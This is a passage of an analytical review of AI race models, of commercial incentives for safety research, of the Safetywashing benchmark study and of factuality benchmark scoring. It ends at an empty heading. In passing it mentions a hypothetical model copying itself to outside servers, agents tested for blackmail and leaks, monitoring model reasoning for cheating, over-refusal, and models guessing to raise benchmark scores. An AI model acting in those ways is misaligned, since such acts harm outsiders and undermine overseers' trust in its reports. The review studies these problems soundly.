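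One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the improvement from binding all three. Most of it comes from the restrained lab's own cut, since by Gan's formula the chance of catastrophe would be about 61% even if the rivals had not reacted. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

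In Gan's model, requiring more safety research has a limited effect because labs race faster when the race is safer. Raising the share of compute that every lab must devote to safety from 5% to 25% leads the labs to put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%. Openness has a larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance all of them. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also reaches foreign competitors.

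In the separate paper on allocating compute, Gan finds that whether extra safety compute should come from customers or capability research also depends on whether research compute can serve customers after the takeoff. If it can do so immediately, slowing research delays both better models and a large expansion of service, so customers lose less if the extra safety compute comes from their share now. If the equipment is unsuited to serving customers, they lose little from the delay, and capability research should contribute too. Under the main assumptions, taking compute from capability research hurts customers less than taking it from their share when they would get less than 63.5% of compute after the takeoff.

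The more safety compute a regulator demands, the stronger the case for taking some of it from capability research, because each further unit taken from customers hurts them more as their share shrinks. A lab should do more of the extra safety research at the start, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. With a moderate limit on lost service, moving compute from customers to early safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers that chance by less than one further percentage point.

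### More firms, and firms that watch each other

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets firms choose their safety effort, which Gan does not. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

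Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower risk depends on that same critical number of competitors. UChicago Harris describes the favourable case as a market with few competitors, where firms can use the extra resources to increase both safety and speed. The finding complicates proposals to limit every lab's compute. It also suggests a selfish reason for a lab to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds its rivals lets it slow down without falling behind.

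Gan agrees that more racing labs mean more danger. In the main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to safety, but in Gan's model rivals may respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down or speeding up, or may not respond at all, depending on the size of the prize and the number of labs. With the numbers Gan chose, they don't respond.

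*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its capability, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk does not fall as the capability moves further above the threshold.

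The firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain an arrangement in which the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety makes the pausing arrangement easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability does at full speed.

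The finding that great danger stops a race contradicts *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. The disagreement is largely about what one lab's restraint can achieve. Holding back can prevent the catastrophe only if the rival sees the pause and pauses too. If the rival will deploy regardless, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to the decision. Whether rivals can see a pause therefore matters as much as how much the labs fear the catastrophe.

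*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, studies how firms' decisions to stop development depend on how quickly they see whether a rival has stopped. In the model, a firm that stops cannot start again and creates no further danger. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. Both stop if they see each other's decisions immediately. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues unaware.

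When trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, both race to disaster. At a middling level of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. These results differ from the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because teams in the earlier model make a single choice and can't respond to what they learn. Real labs respond to each other constantly, so the 2026 model seems more realistic for them. But much of what a lab has built is hidden until release, and Fudenberg and Koh find that such a lag makes pacing harder, since a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

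### What the models assume

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements, and calls the result an illustration. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. Gan acknowledges that the contest plays a large part in the decision to race mostly because of the starting assumptions.

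The model's result depends heavily on the level of risk. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the model does not reproduce the assumed race at any strength of contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the probability of catastrophe lower, at 5 to 10%, but argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. This is plausible but is another judgement. Both of Gan's papers are single-author preprints. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and reports checking all of its output.

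The models also treat safety as one quantity. A real lab chooses between testing for weapons knowledge, filtering training data, monitoring its agents and much else, and competition may encourage some of this work while discouraging the rest. Gan's racing labs and Fudenberg and Koh's firms do not choose their safety effort, so those models support the claim that rivals leave too little time for safety research, but do not show that rivals do less of it each month. They also do not cover ordinary product competition over launches and subscriptions. Gan's racing labs, for example, gain nothing from customers during the takeoff and compete only for a prize at the end.

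### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave under competitive pressure by having more than 300 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round.

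The more often a player chose unsafe development, the greater the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers capped this chance at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. They had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, with the odds nearly doubling in the fullest statistical models. This was the most robust result, and it fits the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to make an unsafe choice, but this result was statistically significant in only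 one of the two fullest models. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates were in the opposite direction. Because the researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models in place of people and reports that the models' strategies were more extreme. The original design has two larger limitations as evidence about labs. Only the player who took a risk could suffer the setback, so the experiment did not test what people do when a disaster would also hurt their rival or a bystander. Everyone also played against an opponent, so there was no comparison group of people developing alone.

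## Which safety work earns money and which does not

A lab can spend more on safety and still do less to protect the public. Suppose 50 of its 100 safety staff make its models more reliable for customers, and the other 50 study how strangers might misuse them. If the lab moves to 90 people on reliability and 30 on misuse, its safety staff grows by a fifth while its work on misuse shrinks by two fifths. In theoretical models of the AI race that treat safety as one quantity, this change would be an improvement.

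Safety work earns money when it improves something customers notice and will pay for. A business wants a model that follows its instructions and works the same way every day. A business whose AI agent reads incoming email also wants the agent to ignore malicious messages telling it to forward company files, an attack called prompt injection. But few customers will pay extra to protect strangers or to fund research into failures nobody has seen yet.

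*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) draws a similar line using the economics of accidents. When a chatbot gives customers bad advice, the harm is small, frequent and easy to notice. A company that solved hallucination would gain a large advantage, so Trout expects competition to lead companies to fund that work. The opposite extreme is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. Its victims are not customers, and preventing such a rare event wins the lab little business. A coding agent that shuts down a customer's main systems falls in between, because the customer would pay to avoid the accident but can't easily judge the risk beforehand.

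In the economic theory that Trout reviews, companies with very similar products may overspend on visible safety features to take each other's customers. Competition can also make labs spend too little on exploratory research. This research costs the same however many customers a lab has, so each lab earns less from it as more rivals divide the market, and those rivals can often use the results for free.

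Trout's evidence that labs neglect rare disasters is weaker than the theory. It consists mainly of press reports about rushed tests, OpenAI's closure of its superintelligence alignment team, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question's examples included biased AI decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But the survey measured opinions, not spending. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the paper recommends compulsory insurance.

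### How human feedback became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research and became one of the most valuable product methods in the industry. It addresses the problem that people often recognise what they want from a machine but can't write it down exactly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) recounts how Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's judgements in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs. Researchers later applied the method to summarising text, then to general assistants.

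Developers start with a pre-trained language model and ask people to compare different answers it gives to the same request. They use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. What the language model learns depends on what the raters prefer, so the method can serve both safety and product goals.

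OpenAI's researchers presented training with human feedback as part of their work on aligning AI with human intentions, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) also made a business case for it. Human feedback made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, so for the tasks that OpenAI's customers set, spending more on alignment was a better use of money than training larger models. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year, and all the leading labs now use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). OpenAI's staff said they wanted models that were "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", while Google's said they wanted to "further improve Bard", its chatbot at the time.

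Commercial success led to much more work on RLHF itself. Trout notes that companies have refined it extensively, and *RLHF Deciphered* criticizes research for being stuck on variations of the same components. Many experts doubt that such refinements will be enough for much more capable systems. Some want entirely new designs with mathematical guarantees of safety, which no current product needs.

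It is harder to tell whether RLHF took money from exploratory safety research. Without a profitable method to refine, labs might have spent more on exploratory work, but they might equally have put the money into larger models. Ouyang and colleagues argue that working on real products helps safety researchers, because they learn which methods work and have to keep up with new models.

RLHF's popularity also made it easier to describe product work as safety work. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) criticises the common claim that RLHF ensures commercial models conform to human values. In practice, crowd-workers often rank answers by how helpful, harmless and honest they seem. These rankings are useful, but they reflect what raters can judge from an answer, and raters may reward flattery or miss a danger.

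### When only one goal is measured

Managers can also discourage safety work without meaning to. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary, even when it can measure the other tasks perfectly.

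Suppose an engineer at a lab has 40 hours a week for two tasks. One is to raise a customer-satisfaction score, which the lab checks every day. The other is to look for rare dangerous behaviour in a model. This work is hard to measure, because a week without discoveries could mean the model is safe or the engineer did very little. On each task, the first 20 hours a week are worth $300 an hour to the lab, and each further hour is worth $100.

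On a flat salary, the engineer splits the time evenly, as the lab asked, and produces $12,000 of value. The lab then offers a bonus equivalent to $10 per hour spent on the satisfaction score. If the engineer enjoys both tasks equally, they spend all 40 hours on the score, and the value falls to $8,000. Even if the engineer works 50 hours because of the bonus, the value is only $9,000, and the lab has to pay the bonus as well.

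Many engineers care about safety. Suppose one would give up as much as $15 an hour to keep doing safety work. A bonus of $10 an hour for working on customer satisfaction instead would change nothing, but a bonus of $20 an hour would end the safety work completely. Product competition can have the same effect as a larger bonus, because managers have more reason to reward a small gain in customer satisfaction with promotions and compute when it can decide which company wins a contract.

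The example assumes that the lab wants the safety work and loses money when that work stops. If only outsiders would be harmed by the dangerous behaviour, a profit-seeking manager might reassign the engineer deliberately, and measuring the safety work better would not bring it back. Better measurement helps when a lab values safety work but can't see it, and only if the safety tests actually measure safety.

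### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. It combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score per model. The benchmarks that best separated the models counted most. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

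They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%.

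| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
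| Lacking knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company can raise its score on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They cite Google DeepMind, which used part of a bias test as a safety measure although scores on that part had a 77% correlation with capability. The test's designers had included that part only for comparison, as ordinary question-answering.

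One objection to research on satisfying human preferences is that it is "business alignment", because the preferences mostly concern commercial tasks such as writing code and editing text. Ren and colleagues distrust such verbal arguments, for or against, but the 78.7% correlation in their study gives this one some support. They recommend that safety researchers focus on problems that greater capability will not solve.

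Customers may pay for safety work even if it has a low correlation with capability. Jailbreak resistance does not improve with capability, for example, but a bank may pay for a chatbot that strangers can't trick into saying something that embarrasses the bank. The correlation for weapons is negative almost by construction, because the benchmark gives models a better score for knowing less. The study is more useful for identifying problems that will probably persist unless a lab deliberately works on them than for predicting which work will earn money.

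*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an online summary of the study, drew criticism in its comments. A commenter called shash42 pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. A high correlation might therefore reflect labs' past choices, and a researcher could change it by picking different models. The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations did not prove a causal link and might not hold for future models. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, noted that a company gains little from advertising a score that barely rises, even if the score closely follows capability. adamk largely accepted this too.

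shash42's objection matters for the question of money. If truthfulness improves in more capable models because customers demand it and labs pay for it, the improvement is not free. It could stop if customers lost interest, even while capability continued to rise.

### What later studies found

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents using models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that did better on knowledge tests also completed more retail customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 (1 is a perfect match). But they were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. In an expanded group of 40 models, this second correlation shrank to −0.16, with a wide margin of error. Ren and colleagues' correlations also came from a fairly small group of models, so the exact percentages are somewhat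 uncertain.

Other work on agents also suggests that safety does not simply follow capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that several benchmark developers found more capable models easier to attack or more prone to misbehave on their own, though the paper did not check those results independently. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), training aimed directly at safety made agents much less vulnerable than their general capability would predict. If so, an agent's safety depends a great deal on whether the lab pays for that training.

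*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known kinds of failure, while just two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. A manager who rewards benchmark scores will therefore give safety staff little reason to look for new dangers.

### Three hard cases

Over-refusal, a model's refusal of harmless requests, annoys customers, so labs have a commercial reason to reduce it. They can do this by making the model better at recognising danger or by making it less careful. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter blocks 95 of the dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the lab loosens the filter, it might block only 1,000 harmless requests but also let through ten more dangerous ones. Customers would see about 9,000 fewer refusals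 a day but would have no way of knowing that more dangerous requests were getting through.

Better research could reduce both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues found almost no relation, across 18 models, between avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, so labs may not have to trade one for the other. An apparent trade-off among the first seven models disappeared when the researchers added more. However, their measure also counts a model as avoiding harm if it tries to do something harmful and fails. Benchmarks can also encourage excessive caution. On one where models judge whether an agent's behaviour was unsafe, always answering "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models tested.

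Security for model weights also serves both the lab and the public. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying for its development, and may be able to remove its safeguards. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $1 billion in lost business and cause $10 billion of harm to outsiders. An upgrade that makes theft two percentage points less likely saves the lab $20 million on average, and saves the lab and the public together $220 million. If the upgrade costs $50 million, a lab that considers only its profits won't buy it. The lab also has more commercial reason to guard against a competitor than against a criminal group that wouldn't take its customers.

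Of the three, research into whether people can monitor a model's reasoning has the least certain commercial value. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and staff or another model can read these for signs of cheating. Researchers study whether the written steps show what actually led to the answer, and whether some kinds of training make them less revealing. Labs have their own reasons to pay for this work, since engineers can use the steps to find faults, and a company such as Anthropic, which runs thousands of agents internally, needs to know when one misbehaves.

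But the research might also show that a lab should give up a profitable method. Suppose a new kind of model halves the cost of reasoning by replacing written steps with internal calculations that nobody can read. Customers would get equally good answers at a lower price, and a lab that kept the readable version would have higher costs than its rivals. Product competition will probably lead labs to fund monitoring that catches common faults in today's agents, but a lab may have to absorb the extra cost of keeping its future models readable.

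## Factuality research and the benchmarks labs compete on

Product competition is more likely to improve factuality than to advance most safety work, because customers can leave a chatbot that they catch inventing things. *SimpleQA Verified*, a 2025 Google paper by Haas, Yona and colleagues, describes hallucination as a barrier to adoption, especially in business uses that depend on reliable facts. Yet errors fell only moderately in the three years after ChatGPT's release, according to *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary in The Algorithmic Bridge.

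Customers can only punish a company for the errors they find. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases they had believed were real. If a chatbot gets a date wrong in a biography and the reader never checks it, the reader won't complain and the company loses nothing.

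### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began putting AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, at the top of search results across the United States. Its Bard chatbot had made a factual error in launch material the year before, so the company knew how much attention a mistake could attract. Users soon found absurd answers. Fortune (2024) reported that one overview recommended running with scissors as cardio, another eating rocks for their minerals, and a third mixing about an eighth of a cup of glue into pizza sauce to hold the cheese on.

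In *AI Overviews*, a post from the weeks after the launch, Google explained what had gone wrong. The language model works with Google's ranking of web pages, and an overview should contain only information that the top results support. This gives some protection against invention but little against bad sources. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious page discussed the question. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article republished by a geological software company, and the overview repeated its joke as advice. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum.

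Google concluded that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way chatbots do. It may be right about the cause, but a person who searched for rocks still saw a false statement where Google puts its answers.

The company made more than a dozen technical changes. It reduced its use of satire and forum posts as sources, and it stopped showing overviews for some nonsensical questions and others where they weren't helping. It also tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. Several of these changes prevent errors by not showing an overview. A search engine can do this with little loss to the user, who still gets a page of links, while a chatbot that declines to answer may have nothing else to offer.

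Google's quick response is good evidence that public embarrassment can change a product. There is less evidence about how accurate the overviews were overall. Google said that in its tests they were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows extracts from web pages, but it published no error rate. It reported that overviews broke its content rules on fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries, but those rules cover harmful and obscene material, and most factual mistakes don't break them.

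### How researchers reduce errors

AI Overviews rely on retrieval. The system searches for pages relevant to the question, adds passages from them to the model's input, and instructs the model to answer from those passages and link to the pages. A company can keep the system up to date without retraining the model, and users can check the links. The method fails when the sources are bad, or when the model misreads them or adds something they don't contain.

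Researchers test for such additions by giving a model a document and asking it to answer only from that document. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, describes Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test, which used 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Three judge models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, first checked whether a response adequately answered the request, so that a model could not score well by saying almost nothing. They then checked whether the document supported the response.

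Long answers are hard to grade as right or wrong. A 500-word biography might contain 40 claims, of which 38 are true. Researchers therefore split the answer into separate claims, look for evidence on each, and report the share that the evidence supports. Because human checking is slow and expensive, a second model usually does it, and that model also makes mistakes.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an automatic judge errs when it looks for contradictions in answers to questions about images. Human annotators checked the same answers sentence by sentence. The judge caught 78% of the answers in which people found a contradiction, but people agreed with only 63% of its warnings. A lab that used this judge as a training signal would often penalise a model for correct answers.

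Abstention is a third line of work. Developers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, then train it to say "I don't know" on the kinds of questions it usually gets wrong. They can also add a filter without retraining the model. The filters in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) give each response a confidence score between 0 and 1 and flag responses below a chosen threshold as likely hallucinations.

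One way to get such a score is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. A leading Chinese model, asked three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told to reply only if it knew, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, and a filter could have detected the problem from the disagreement alone. This method can't catch errors that a model makes consistently, such as popular misconceptions.

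A filter works only if the model's confidence scores match how often it is right, a property called calibration. When a well-calibrated model states 75% confidence, it is right about 75% of the time. Researchers measure calibration by grouping a model's answers by stated confidence and calculating the share of each group that is correct. If only half the answers in the 75% group are correct, the model is overconfident, and a filter set at 75% will let through more errors than users expect.

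Calibration, or matching confidence to accuracy, is different from knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of its staff's research, gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. In the Safetywashing study, scores for avoiding common misconceptions closely tracked general capability, but calibration scores hardly did. A lab that builds larger models will probably make them more knowledgeable without extra effort, but it may have to work on calibration separately.

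### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to both pre-training and the way the industry scores its models. Three of the four researchers who wrote it worked at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

In pre-training, a model learns things that follow patterns, such as spelling, much more reliably than arbitrary facts such as birthdays. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the data contains no errors. The proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, which implies that if a fifth of the birthdays you have seen appeared only once, roughly a fifth of the ones you see next will be new to you. The base model has learned to imitate text that states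 birthdays plainly, so when it doesn't know a birthday, it gives a plausible date.

Post-training should teach the model to say when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and his co-authors argue that benchmarks discourage this, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 40% chance of being right, it earns 0.4 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

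Their remedy is to take away points for errors. The test-setter chooses a confidence threshold, t, and each error costs t/(1−t) points. If t is 0.75, an error costs 3 points. The model that is 40% sure now has a 40% chance of gaining 1 point and a 60% chance of losing 3, so guessing earns 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 on average, and it should abstain. At 80% confidence, answering earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is better than nothing. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

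For any threshold t, if a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t). This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Setting t to 0 gives the usual scoring, in which a guess can only raise the score, and setting it to 0.9 deducts 9 points for each error.

Some school examinations have deducted marks for wrong answers for decades, and earlier hallucination tests did too. Kalai and his co-authors also propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would, and applying this scoring to the main benchmarks instead of a few specialised ones. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

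OpenAI illustrates the problem using the results of two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows apply different penalties to them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
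| Points if each error costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points if each error costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of about one point per error, a model that always said "I don't know" would have outscored both. But neither model was told of a penalty, and they might have abstained more if they had been.

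### Objections and a later test

The argument proves that guessing raises scores, but not that labs have trained their models to guess for this reason. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that developers effectively optimise for scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data and algorithms. This is plausible, and OpenAI's staff are in a position to know. The paper cites no internal decision at any lab, though, and blaming the whole industry's tests also suits OpenAI better than blaming its own training.

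The 2026 paper tests how scoring would affect a decision to adopt a method. The researchers asked four models each SimpleQA question twice. If a model judged its own two answers consistent, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The error rates in the table are the paper's accuracy figures minus its scores with a one-point penalty for each error.

| | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after (approximate) |
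|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

A manager who judged the method by accuracy alone would reject it for all four models, but would adopt it for all four after subtracting a point for each error. When the questions stated the penalty for an error, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

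That last result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because no single procedure did best under every rule. When errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced abstention with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The method also needs three calls to the model for each question, a noticeable extra cost for a company with millions of free users.

Telling the models the penalty for errors did not eliminate their overconfidence either. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models still scored below zero without the method.

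Kalai and his co-authors acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't specify a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that adapts well to stated penalties may still guess. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude. "Probably in the 1840s" is often more useful than either a precise guess or a refusal, but a grader with only three categories can't give it proper credit.

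Accuracy may also improve so much that abstention hardly matters, particularly when models can search the web. The 2025 paper cites several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But some questions have no findable answer, and when a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or abstain.

Benchmarks are only one source of pressure to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the guessing argument to the reward models that labs use in post-training. If a reward model scores confident, detailed answers higher than accurate ones, training will produce invented details even if public benchmarks stop rewarding guesses.

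### How the tests count an error

Four widely used factuality tests treat a wrong answer differently.

| Test | Built by | Main number | Does a wrong answer score worse than abstaining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (2024) | OpenAI | F1, though others often quote accuracy | Yes on F1, no on accuracy |
| SimpleQA Verified (2025) | Google DeepMind and Google Research | F1 | Yes |
| FACTS (2025) | Google DeepMind, other Google teams and Kaggle | Accuracy | No |
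| AA-Omniscience (2025) | Artificial Analysis | Right answers minus wrong ones | Yes |

OpenAI limited its SimpleQA test to 4,326 short questions with short answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI's paper on the test, explains that it did this because long answers can contain dozens of claims and are hard to check. The paper leaves open whether a model that does well on SimpleQA will also be accurate in longer answers. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says the ideal model gets as many right as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum.

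The F1 score combines two percentages, the share of all questions a model gets right and the share of attempted questions it gets right, in an average that stays closer to the lower one. On F1, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score about 30 and o4-mini about 24, so the order reverses. F1 still encourages some guessing, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1. A model with an F1 of 56 should answer any question on which it is more than 28% sure, which is a low standard for medicine or law. Kalai and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that accuracy is often the headline number for SimpleQA anyway, though its creators intended otherwise.

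Haas and colleagues at Google found serious faults in OpenAI's SimpleQA test. Some of the official answers were wrong, and 119 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a lab could have raised its score by improving its model's knowledge of that one subject. For SimpleQA Verified, they removed duplicates, corrected answers and balanced the topics. They also favoured questions that leading models got wrong, so that developers would still have "headroom to hill-climb". The phrase suggests that the people who build benchmarks expect labs to treat them as targets.

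Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new test, with an F1 of 55.6. Google's report that its own model won its own test invites suspicion, though the same model had also led on OpenAI's original. Competition probably helped improve the benchmark, since Google had good reason to look for faults in a rival's test, and other labs can now use the corrected version.

FACTS is broader, testing whether models can answer from memory, use a search engine, describe images and stay within a supplied document. It averages the four accuracy scores. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers to the memory questions. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel that included OpenAI's and xAI's models and found the same ranking.

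FACTS also rewards guessing, as its creators acknowledge, because its headline score is accuracy. On the memory questions, OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right and declined to answer 1.9%, while the company's newer GPT-5 got 55.7% right and declined 13.3%. The older model scored higher despite giving about ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. In the search section, Claude Opus 4.5 made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro but scored ten points lower because it declined to answer more often. FACTS publishes these secondary figures, but they don't affect the overall score.

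Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, made the AA-Omniscience benchmark and had no model of its own in the ranking. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models without web access on 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and told them that it was better to abstain than to be wrong. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and abstaining earns nothing. Overall scores range from −100 to 100.

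Only three models scored above zero at the benchmark's launch in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it answered only 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but about 49% incorrectly. This scoring has its own loophole, since a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

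Jackson and his co-authors also report a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it did not get right. This rate is easy to misread. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of the questions wrongly.

Live in the Future, a website, made this mistake with results for models from the first half of 2026. It gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, then divides the second by the first and reports about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it answered 37% of all questions wrongly, or about 0.65 for every right answer. The site also gives hallucination rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. All these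 figures are second-hand, and the site misread one of them, so they are only a rough guide.

### Whether research follows the score

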